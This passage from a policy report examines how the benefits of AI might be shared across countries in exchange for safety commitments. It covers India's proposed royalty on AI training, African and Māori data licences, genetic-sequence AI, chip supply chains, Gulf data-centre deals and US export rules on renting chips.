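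What the leader has to offer depends on how much it asks the other country to give up. A country with no AI industry might accept inspections in return for subsidised models, but China would be very unlikely to give up its most advanced programme for cheaper subscriptions. It would want protection against American dominance, such as technology to strengthen its own defences or a say in how the United States used its strongest systems. The United States would then be sharing power as well as wealth, and would lose part of the lead it wanted to protect.

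China would also have to believe the promise. Governments can build trust by moving in small steps that either side can reverse, or by handing assets to a third party who releases them only if both sides comply. These methods work while the stronger state still has something to lose. If AI made one country so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking a deal, other countries could put little trust in its earlier commitments, and they can foresee this before they sign.

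### If markets spread the benefits anyway

A benefit is a poor incentive if a country can get it without signing anything. In early 2025, people in most countries could already use the main chatbots, prices were falling fast, and anyone could download models close to the best. In late 2026, open models are still only months behind. A government that can download a nearly equivalent model has little reason to admit inspectors in exchange for the leading one, just as a firm that can download a gene sequence has little reason to sign a contract for the sample.

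However, markets reach some people much sooner than others. GovAI calculated in January 2025 that a year of ChatGPT at 20 dollars a month cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through a programming interface cost about 18 dollars a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Those prices quickly went out of date, but cheaper models don't help people who are offline. In 2023, only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa used the internet.

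The objection is stronger against some offers than others. Chat access will probably be a weak incentive for most governments. Large amounts of compute will be a stronger one, because chips are scarce and expensive. Many poor countries would also value internet cables and electricity supplies, but a leader could not easily withdraw them after a breach.

### Spreading dangerous capabilities

The benefits that governments want most may also be the most dangerous to share. A powerful general model that helps a country's chemists could also help somebody make a weapon, and a large supply of chips could let a new developer join the AI race and cut corners on testing. Harm from either could cross borders, and it might hit poor countries hardest because they have fewer resources to respond.

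Leaders can reduce the danger by keeping control of what they share. They can let users query a model over the internet without handing over a copy, and refuse dangerous requests. Cloud companies can check whether a customer is using its computing time to train a large model. Researchers have also proposed chips with built-in limits on their use, but these need much more development. Sharing narrow tools, such as one that reads X-rays, is less risky.

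These controls make sharing safer but less valuable to a government that wants independence. A country gains a service but loses some control when its hospitals run on a foreign model, under foreign rules, and a foreign company can see how the country uses it. The trade may still be a good one, especially for a country that would otherwise have no comparable service, but it is hard to call it technological self-determination.

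### When conditions become coercion

Even a fair offer can become coercive as the recipient comes to rely on it. Suppose our middle-income country accepts subsidised AI and over five years rebuilds its tax office and schools around it. The provider could then threaten to cut off access unless the country changes its vote at the UN. Zimbabwe lost American health aid after refusing a deal that included sharing pathogens, which shows that such pressure is realistic.

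GovAI describes a subtler version in which a leading state restricts a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to lift the restriction in return for concessions. The certification scheme could work this way. Its supporters can reply that every member, including the leading states, faces the same rules, and that countries exporting unsafe products have no right to sell in every market. That reply is persuasive if poorer states help write the standards. Otherwise, the leading states could choose rules that their own companies already meet and that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

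Some safeguards would help under any design. The agreement could limit the conditions to AI safety, so that the provider could not add demands about trade or diplomacy. It could also require notice before the provider cuts off benefits, and let a body that the provider does not control decide whether a breach has occurred. Leading states may resist this last safeguard, because it would take away much of the influence that made sharing attractive to them.

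### Whether leading states would pay

Governments have a poor record of sharing wealth abroad. The UN's target for rich countries is to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded it. Leaders have further reasons to hold back on AI, because they consider it important to national security and their companies compete with poorer countries for chips. GovAI expects sharing to be most contentious when AI's capabilities matter most strategically, which is also when a safety agreement would be most valuable.

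The main reply is that sharing can benefit the leading country. Exporting AI builds markets for its companies, and a safety agreement protects its citizens. But a country bargaining only for its own safety would pass over small, poor countries with few chips. Commercial motives give it little reason to include them, because they usually have few paying customers too.

### Benefits as something owed

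If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that everyone has a moral claim to gain from advanced technology, a leader in AI that demands safety commitments first is setting conditions on something it already owes. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) do not go that far, but they give some reasons for this view. They worry that "sharing" may reproduce dependency, and that talk of benefits appears to deny the "extractive roots" of AI's profits. They compare AI with genetic resources, where poorer countries have usually supplied the material without receiving the resulting products. They also expect an approach built around American interests to concentrate power further.

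Their remedy still depends on bargaining power. They want researchers to identify countries that can make demands, such as India, which has a huge market for AI services, and to study regional alliances. By negotiating together, as the African countries have tried to do in the pandemic talks, countries could win better terms than they would get alone, but those outside the alliance would depend on its members' generosity.

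The fairness argument is weaker when a leader requires a laboratory to keep a powerful biology model secure, because this protects people whom a theft could harm, and someone with a right to a benefit can still owe others care in using it. The argument is stronger when a leader refuses clinics cheap medical software until their government opens a data centre to inspectors, because this uses patients as leverage. But the safety proposals may need that kind of pressure to bring in a reluctant government.

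A sensible compromise would be for leading states to fund internet connections, health tools and training unconditionally, and attach safety conditions only to large supplies of chips and the most powerful models. GovAI likewise recommends starting now with digital infrastructure and narrow applications, because they are useful and carry little risk. Leading states would lose little leverage, because inspections matter most in countries with large data centres, and those countries probably want chips more than subsidised clinic software.

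### UN, Indian and Chinese initiatives

The international bodies now working on AI have mostly kept benefits and safety duties separate. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed on terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither has chips or money to distribute, or the power to penalise an unsafe developer.

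The main advantage of the panel and the Dialogue is their broad membership. A UN advisory body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. The panel and the Dialogue give those 118 countries a place to say which benefits they want, and any bargain would need that information.

The UN's advisory body on AI also proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and the Secretary-General followed with a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity. The Cali Fund's experience is a reason to worry about relying on voluntary financing. Donors have so far made modest pledges through their own programmes. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about 100 million dollars in 2023 to AI-driven development in Africa, and an American-led partnership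 pledged another 100 million in 2024. By comparison, GovAI cited a forecast that the compute for a single leading training run might cost a billion dollars by 2027. The donors' programmes aim at development and don't require recipients to accept inspections or limits on AI.

India hosted the fourth global AI summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Earlier summits included China and obtained safety commitments from major AI companies, so the series has dealt with both sides of a possible bargain. But its commitments are voluntary, and a government or company that breaks one loses no benefits.

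China has put more emphasis on sharing. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among three principles and includes help with AI infrastructure for poorer countries. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a Chinese-led body with contributors from several other countries, presents this proposal as part of China's contribution to global governance. It also suggests AI development funds, criticises countries that use export controls for strategic advantage, and calls for a system centred on the UN.

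China's offer, as the conference describes it, does not make benefits depend on safety duties. This could make the organisation more attractive to developing countries than an American scheme that requires inspections. It would also weaken the American scheme, because a government that lost its chips or models for breaking safety rules might be able to turn to China. Conditional sharing would therefore work much better if the United States and China agreed on at least a few minimum rules and both refused to supply countries that broke them.

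## Countries that supply data for AI

Much of the data AI developers need comes from countries with no leading AI company. People in those countries write web pages, record radio programmes and let scientists sample their soil. Some of their governments and communities now want something in return from the companies that train AI systems on this material. Their bargaining position is like Indonesia's with its flu viruses only if they can withhold something developers still need.

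### India's proposed royalty on AI training

India proposes to set terms for AI training through legislation rather than refuse access to data. In April 2025 the department that oversees copyright appointed an eight-member committee on AI, which published a working paper on 8 December. Under the plan, AI developers would have the right to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and would pay royalties set by statute, according to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The royalties would depend on revenue, and a central body would collect them for all copyright owners. Developers would owe nothing until they commercialised their systems, according to TaxTMI's report on the government's announcement.

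Suppose a developer buys a Tamil publisher's e-books and trains a chatbot on them. The publisher could not object. Once the developer sold subscriptions, the developer would pay a share of its revenue to the central body, which would divide the money among copyright owners. At a rate of 1%, revenue of 500 million dollars would produce a pool of 5 million dollars, or ten dollars each for half a million owners.

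Technology companies had wanted free use of works for training, and creators had wanted voluntary licences, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The DPIIT committee rejected both. It argued that free use would weaken the incentives of authors, artists and journalists, The Mainstream reports. Under its proposal, creators would be paid but could not refuse to license their work, according to Bansal's *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No Opt-Out* (2025). The legal scholar Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright*, asks whether the royalty is a tax. It does resemble one, since it requires nobody's consent and goes to a central body. But the Cali Fund lacks such a compulsory charge.

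For text and images, the committee would end each owner's right to refuse and rely on a common pool. India's negotiators took nearly the opposite position on genetic sequences, defending national claims against the common pool. In both cases, the Indian state keeps the decision.

India could make a foreign company pay because the company wants to sell in its large market. A small country that passed the same law would have less power to do this. The money would go to copyright owners, so many people whose data trains AI would get nothing, including a patient whose scan helped train a medical system. Copyright treaties generally require governments to treat foreign authors like their own, so some of the money might go to publishers in London or New York.

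A charge on revenue makes proof fairly easy. Officials would need to know that a developer had trained on works the licence covers, but not which novel improved which answer. Practically every general chatbot has been trained on such works. Dividing the money between, say, a novelist and a newspaper archive would be the hard part. The charge could also cover works that developers copied years ago, if the law said so, because an old model can still earn money. It would not cover pirated books, since the licence applies only to works accessed lawfully.

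None of this is law yet. The committee promised a second paper within two months, but in October 2026 Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that nobody had prepared it. The Delhi High Court gave India's first decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. If Indian courts hold that training needs no permission, copyright owners will have no permission to withhold, and only a new statute could get them paid.

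### Language data with different terms for outsiders

Communities that speak less common languages have no large market to use as leverage, so some attach conditions to their data. The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) for African datasets. Ordinary open licences give a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but the company has the computing power to turn the data into a product first. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, notes that such products can crowd out local ones before local developers have time to use the data.

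The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners wrote a narrower licence, Esethu, for recordings in isiXhosa. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes its terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had earlier written the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship.

| | NOODL | Esethu | Kaitiakitanga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the data freely | Anyone in a country that the World Bank does not class as high-income | Researchers anywhere and African companies | Nobody by default, since Te Hiku uses it only for the benefit of Māori |
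| What others must do | Pay, or provide another benefit that the data's owner chooses, before using it | Companies from outside Africa pay a fee | Get Te Hiku's agreement |
| Where the benefit goes | To whoever provides the dataset | Into new recordings in isiXhosa or other African languages | To Māori |

Under NOODL, a German company that wanted recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers, would have to contact the people who made them and agree on a benefit, such as money, computing time or training. A Nigerian start-up could use the recordings without such an agreement. So could a large Chinese AI company, as Tarkowski pointed out in April 2026, because China counted as a developing country. If the World Bank reclassified China, its companies would have a five-year grace period, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* by CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre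 that helped create the licence.

A user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the data, but can regain it by fixing the breach within 30 days. This does little against a company that never asked for permission. The Dholuo speakers would have to discover that the company had trained on their recordings, which is hard because training sets are usually secret, and then sue, probably abroad. Tarkowski describes enforcement as an open question. Unclear licensing makes it harder. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba found that most of the 249 African language projects they examined lacked clear copyright and licensing information, so a company could plausibly say that it did not know the terms.

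Few datasets use NOODL so far. Tarkowski knew of only the Dholuo dataset, but Mozilla's data-sharing site lists at least two others from early 2026. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) consists of recordings of one man reading aloud in Bulu, a Cameroonian language. Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) has about 350 clips from Ugandan radio, but they are in English, which companies can get elsewhere.

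Esethu has the clearest plan for raising money, but its projection looks doubtful. Its designers project that licence fees could expand their dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 hours in a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. If new recordings cost the same per hour as the first ones, a year of that income would pay for fewer than two extra hours. Reaching 893 hours would take many more paying customers, and Rajab and colleagues do not report having any.

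The Māori case shows how hard it is to withdraw data that a company has already copied. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. This included 1,381 hours of Māori, which OpenAI used without asking Māori people for permission. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Te Hiku's Māori language technology project in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Someone later requested Whisper's removal from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in the discussion *Māori language governance & removal*. But OpenAI had published Whisper for anyone to download, so deleting one copy would not have withdrawn it, just as a country cannot recall a genome from GenBank.

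New Zealand's law recognises the Māori language as a treasure that belongs to the Māori people (Kukutai, 2024). But it cannot protect Te Hiku's database, according to a 2024 report by the news site Newsroom, cited in B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*.

Te Hiku has done better by collecting and using data itself. More than 2,500 people recorded over 300 hours of labelled speech for it in ten days, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Its system now recognises Māori with 92% accuracy. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports a similar choice by the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan, who held back a synthetic Māori voice and is discussing with three tribes how they might become its guardians. A local company donated a year of hosting and computing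 power. Neither project has made an outside AI company pay, but both gave Māori a working tool that they control, which may be the better result for a community more concerned with control than with income.

### AI models that learn from genetic sequences

A model can learn from a genetic sequence without reproducing it. Suppose the detergent firm stops searching GenBank for a heat-resistant enzyme and asks an AI model to design one. The model has learned from millions of published sequences, including the hot-spring bacterium's, but the new enzyme matches nothing in nature. Nobody, including the model's developer, could say how much that bacterium's sequence contributed to the design.

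The Cali rules avoid this question by charging a share of the whole company's profit or revenue. CBD Secretariat (2024) slides list AI services among the sectors that should contribute, so a large company that sells the enzyme model should pay. It is unclear whether the detergent firm should pay too, because the term "indirect use" is undefined. Each company could claim that the other is the real user.

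The rules are even less clear for general AI companies. A chatbot may have been trained on some DNA sequences and answer biologists' questions about them. If that counts as use, a developer with revenue of 20 billion dollars should pay 20 million at the revenue rate. It could reasonably object, since biology might bring in a tiny part of its sales. But if only specialised biology companies pay, the fund gets nothing from the firms with the most money.

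Contributions remain voluntary, so nobody can make these companies pay, but the rule does cover data already copied. A company should pay for each year it uses sequence data, regardless of when it downloaded the files. The rule would presumably also cover models trained on those files before 2024, though governments have not said so.

Some critics would object even if the money arrived. IPC for Food Sovereignty (2024), an international alliance of small farmers' and indigenous organisations, argues that AI uses shared sequences and traditional knowledge to find functions that companies can patent. Those patents could stop farmers from using crops they had bred themselves, and a payment to a conservation fund would not restore their right to plant them.

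Private contracts can give provider countries more. Basecamp Research (2024), a British company that trains AI models on DNA samples, announced an agreement with Cameroon in August 2024. Cameroon is to receive scientific training, a molecular laboratory, research funding, and royalties when companies use its sequence data in commercial research or to train AI models. These terms are much better than those Cameroon later got from the United States for its pathogens, which included no share of the profits.

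Basecamp built its own database, so it can trace each sample to its origin, which is often impossible with GenBank. R&D World's *Basecamp Research partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA* reports that the company trained its EDEN models entirely on that database, which contains more than 10 trillion units of DNA data. Cameroon would still have to trust the company's records or have the right to audit them.

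Dividing a royalty among countries is harder. Suppose the model designs a drug with sales of 100 million dollars a year, the royalty is 1%, and 2% of the training data came from Cameroon. Dividing the royalty by volume of data would give Cameroon 20,000 dollars a year. That rule is simple, but it rewards a country for supplying many routine sequences and undervalues a rare one that added new information to the training data.

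Basecamp pays because it wants data that nobody else has. Its co-founder, Glen Gowers, says that today's biological models learn from a "narrow slice of life on Earth", and the company plans to expand its training data a hundredfold. Gowers has an interest in saying so, but the company's six years of collecting samples suggest that it believes this. Its demand for new data gives a provider country some leverage, but Basecamp says it has collaborators in 31 countries, so it can sample elsewhere if one government asks for too much.

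Inf'OGM counts about twenty countries with their own rules on sequence data, and they could limit this competition by agreeing on minimum terms. The arrangement also hinders science, since sequences in a private database earn royalties for Cameroon partly because other researchers, including those in poor countries, can't freely use them. Purely private data also falls outside the Cali mechanism, so if more companies worked this way, countries that nobody samples would have less to gain from the common fund.

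### What suppliers can still refuse

A country gets almost no leverage from web pages that developers have already copied, and its share of the total is usually small. About 0.2% of Whisper's training audio was in Māori, so if Māori speakers had been able to withdraw it, OpenAI would have lost one language and kept nearly everything else. Māori speakers who wanted to use Whisper would have lost the most. A bloc of countries could withhold more data, but only data that developers haven't already copied, and it would have to close off websites that its own citizens use.

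Developers also have substitutes. They can pay people to write new text, use existing models to generate synthetic data, or translate English text by machine. Synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but less well in a language that the model handles badly, because its mistakes become part of the next model's training data. Even for such a language, public text may be available. University of Waikato researchers gathered public Wikipedia articles, government documents and theses for a Māori language model. A company that Te Hiku turned away could start with the same material.

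Suppliers are in a stronger position when the data keeps changing. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news needs today's articles, so if a news agency stops supplying them, the service gets worse within days. Indonesia had the same advantage with H5N1 because the virus kept changing. But changing data helps news agencies and publishers more than countries, and an agency's position is weaker if a rival reports the same event.

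Health records probably give these countries their strongest bargaining position. Web crawlers can't reach records held in hospital and government systems, and hospitals add to them every day. A developer may need records from African patients to build a diagnostic tool that works well for them. Governments can refuse to share such records, as Zambia did when it kept them out of its health deal with the United States. But that deal concerned aid and disease surveillance, so it doesn't show what an AI company would pay.

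A health ministry could keep the records on its own computers and let a company train its model there, much as the Africa Group proposes for pathogen data. The company would leave with the trained model but no copy of the records. The ministry would have to negotiate its price before training, because afterwards it could not remove what the model had learned. The records also belong in an important sense to the patients, who may not want their government to sell access at any price.

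Low-resource languages have little digital text or speech, so new recordings are scarce and hard to replace. About 19 million people speak isiXhosa, for example, but Rajab and colleagues found only about 61 hours of publicly available speech recordings. Suppliers may still not get a high price, because many speakers of these languages have little money to spend on AI products, and companies may find it cheaper to leave a language out than to pay for its data. Methods that learn from less data could help suppliers by making a small collection more useful, or hurt them by letting companies manage with what they have already scraped.

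Some hospitals, news agencies and holders of unusual biological samples can therefore bargain over the data they supply, but countries as a whole mostly cannot. Institutions or communities often have the best bargaining positions, and a national government that bargains in their name may not pass on the gains.

### Safety terms in data deals

None of these arrangements trades data for cooperation on AI safety. India's proposal is about paying copyright owners. NOODL's conditions concern credit, sharing and benefits, and Esethu's fees pay for more recordings. Cameroon's agreement with Basecamp provides for money, training and equipment. No supplier asks a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, and none offers to admit inspectors or limit its own AI development in return.

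The closest thing is a restriction on use. Tarkowski mentions the Responsible AI Licenses, which since 2018 have let people share AI models and data on condition that users avoid certain harmful purposes. Te Hiku likewise forbids using one of its tools to build Māori datasets or language models. A supplier could, for example, forbid using its recordings to imitate voices for fraud. Such a clause would cover only that supplier's dataset, though, and a developer could build a dangerous general model without that data.

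Suppliers have reasons to ask only for payment. A community with little leverage would have to give up some of its payment to win a safety promise, while the benefits of safer AI would go to everyone. It would also struggle to check whether the developer kept the promise, because it would have no access to the developer's computers and no staff who could test the models.

Biological data may be an exception, because the same records could serve both benefit-sharing and safety. If laboratories registered everyone who used sequences from dangerous pathogens, as the Africa Group has proposed for benefit-sharing, they could also notice when someone was training a model on those sequences without a good reason. A company that has to show where its training data came from to calculate royalties could show the same records to a safety inspector. Negotiators would have to write both uses into the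 agreement from the start, and companies might resist if they thought royalty audits would turn into safety inspections.

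## Countries that supply or host computing power

Compute is harder to take without payment than data, because governments can interrupt the making of chips, the building of data centres and the supply of electricity. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make advanced chips, or the machines, memory and materials they depend on. The Gulf states, Malaysia, India and others host data centres, offering land, power and sometimes capital. The chip-making countries could cut off the world's supply for years, but they have hardly used that power to ask for a share of AI's benefits. Some host countries have openly bargained for a share, although most of them are easier to replace.

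### What the chip-making countries could withhold

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells machines able to print the finest patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Japanese firms dominate the markets for several of the chemicals and coating machines used to make chips.

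If chip production in Taiwan stopped, buyers would feel it within months because they hold small stocks, and replacing the lost output would take years. TSMC has built factories in Arizona, but most of its advanced capacity is still in Taiwan. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, the effect would be slower because factories would keep using the machines they own, though they depend on ASML for parts and engineers. South Korea is a little easier to replace because the American company Micron makes the same kind of memory, though not enough to replace both Korean suppliers.

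Withholding supplies also leads customers to look elsewhere. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chip materials that South Korean factories needed. Korean companies found other suppliers, some of them domestic, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Chipmaking machines are much harder to replace than chemicals, but China has worked to build its own since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped licensing exports of the most advanced ones to China.

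These governments share control of the supply with the United States, which claims authority over chips that foreigners make abroad with American tools or software. The rule it issued in November 2026 keeps that claim worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military protection, so if Taiwan refused chips to American developers, it would be putting pressure on the country it most needs.

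The four governments also have less reason to try. TSMC negotiates the price of every chip it sells, so Taiwan does not need a treaty to be paid, unlike a country whose microbe's genome is in GenBank. They matter to an AI safety regime mainly as enforcers, since the certification scheme and the MAGIC consortium both rely on suppliers to stop supplying chips to a rule-breaker. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of chip-making machines to China since 2023, so they are able to cut off supply, but they did so on security grounds.

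### Why cheap electricity gives a host little leverage

A host can refuse a building permit or a grid connection, but the company can then build in another country. The host has more leverage once the data centre is running, because the company has sunk billions of dollars into it and the government could raise taxes or power prices. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the operator can put their replacements somewhere else.

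How much a host could charge depends on how much cheaper it is than its rivals. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), by a World Bank economist, estimates this with a trade model of compute covering 85 countries. Each country produces compute from hardware, electricity and a building, up to a capacity limit, and buyers choose between home and foreign suppliers. The model adds two costs to compute bought abroad: network delay, which acts like a loss of goods in transit, and a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost a buyer attaches to relying on a country it does not trust. Lokshin also corrected for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.

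Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of compute, and every country pays roughly the same price for it, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20% between countries. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but nearly all of their potential exports disappear once the model includes distrust among buyers in rich countries. A host that demanded a payment worth a fifth of the service's cost would lose even the largest cost advantage in the model.

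High borrowing costs also hurt poorer countries. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company does, each chip costs about 29 cents more per hour to run. For a data centre running 10,000 chips all year, that adds about 25 million dollars. Among the twenty cheapest producers, moving from the country with the most expensive electricity to the one with the cheapest would save only about 6 million.

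Actual investment is consistent with this. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing countries but rank in the middle on cost. The finding about trust is less certain than the one about costs, because distrust has no market price and the result depends on the size of the premium the model assumes. Kyrgyzstan's small grid and remote location might deter even investors who fully trusted its government.

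Lokshin says low-cost countries lack enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts and political alignment with buyers, among other things. If that is right, a poor host could gain more by becoming credible than by holding out for a higher price. Admitting outside inspectors might be one way to become credible. India is better placed than most because the companies that build there also want to sell to its users.

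### What the Gulf states gave and received

The Gulf states also have cheap energy, but they bargained mainly with money and political ties. The United States had long blocked large chip sales to them for fear that the chips would end up in China. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) presents the campus as part of a new technology partnership between the two governments. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, heads the consortium building it.

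The first approvals were much smaller than the plans. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Humain had said the same day that it wanted 600,000 chips (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). Qatar got far more a year later, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

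| | American approval | Plans | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 in 2025, and no licences for approved users since July 2026 | 5-gigawatt campus, including a first cluster of 1 gigawatt | Two buildings complete, for the first 200 megawatts |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain in 2025 | 600,000 chips, and a 500-megawatt centre with Elon Musk's xAI | A programme of about 27,000 chips due to start in the last quarter, with large deployments from mid-2027 |
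| Qatar | 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres | The rest for QAI, a state-owned company | Approval announced on 23 November |

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the two finished buildings in December, which make up 4% of the planned campus. Humain's 27,000 chips come with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the Emirati buildings could power about 64,000 chips, nearly twice the number that Washington approved for G42 in 2025, though the buildings may not be full. The first Saudi programme covers less than 5% of the chips that Humain said it wanted.

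In return for their access, the Emirates promised to match their data centres at home with investment in American ones, and they supported the United States in its war with Iran. The Commerce Department gave that support as a reason for loosening the rules in July 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* reports that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors.

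The rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right until 6 April 2027, and must apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. Eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are also on the list of companies that need no licence. Any other company in the country needs a licence unless it gets on the list by showing that it can comply with export rules. An American export control officer in the Emirates works with local authorities to stop smuggling.

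Critics questioned the deal's security and the motives behind it. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran did not prove the Emirates could keep a data centre secure. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the deal "smells like" illegal pay-to-play, citing financial ties between President Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

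The host also bears risks. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that since the war the government has been quietly revising the project and rethinking where to put critical infrastructure. An American company can respond to the threat of attack by building elsewhere, but the Emirates cannot.

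### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, amid concern about subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, the office confirmed that Chinese-owned firms needed a licence to buy advanced chips even outside China (Quartz, 2026). But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

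The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts remote access to advanced chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it.

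The rule adds together data centres that an operator runs as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. It also covers later changes, so an operator that bought chips to serve a local bank needs a licence if it then rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

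Host governments have no formal duties under the rule, but they face strong pressure to enforce it. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the United States considers likely routes for smuggling. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, add licence requirements, lower their standing in the export control system or blacklist the companies responsible.

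American-owned companies in those five countries can still get chips without a licence if their suppliers file reports. A Malaysian operator may therefore need a licence for chips that Microsoft, building a data centre nearby, can get without one. The United States can argue that it can supervise its own companies more easily, and that its limits on chip sales to China achieve little if anyone can rent the same chips in a nearby country. But the rule favours foreign owners over local ones, in an industry where margins are small in Lokshin's model. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the threshold may change.

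The rule and the Emirati deal show the same government using chips as a reward in one place and a penalty in another. Each host bargains alone, as African countries do in their health deals with the United States.

### Obligations about safety, and about security or China

The published terms of these arrangements require no host to make AI systems themselves safer.

| Obligation | Where it applies | Purpose |
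|---|---|---|
| Keep chips with approved companies | United Arab Emirates | To stop diversion, above all to China |
| Match investment in American data centres | United Arab Emirates | To bring money to the United States |
| Become an American company | G42 | To place the company under American control |
| Obtain a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies | Data centres everywhere | To stop those companies training advanced models |
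| Vet customers, and block barred users even when they connect remotely | Buyers in China, since January 2026 | To keep chips from foreign militaries and blacklisted companies |

The last row comes from a separate policy, under which the United States decides case by case whether to allow exports of certain chips to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the checks the policy requires.

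A safety obligation would apply to what people do with the chips, whoever they are. It might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to stop training when a test finds one. The November rule cites dangers that also worry AI safety researchers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it restricts users by where their companies are headquartered. An Emirati or Brazilian firm could train an equally dangerous model on the same chips without breaking the rule.

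The United States came closer to a safety bargain in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations" would have received large numbers of chips and access to the most advanced American models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most of the rule's conditions concerned security, such as protecting chips and models from theft. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

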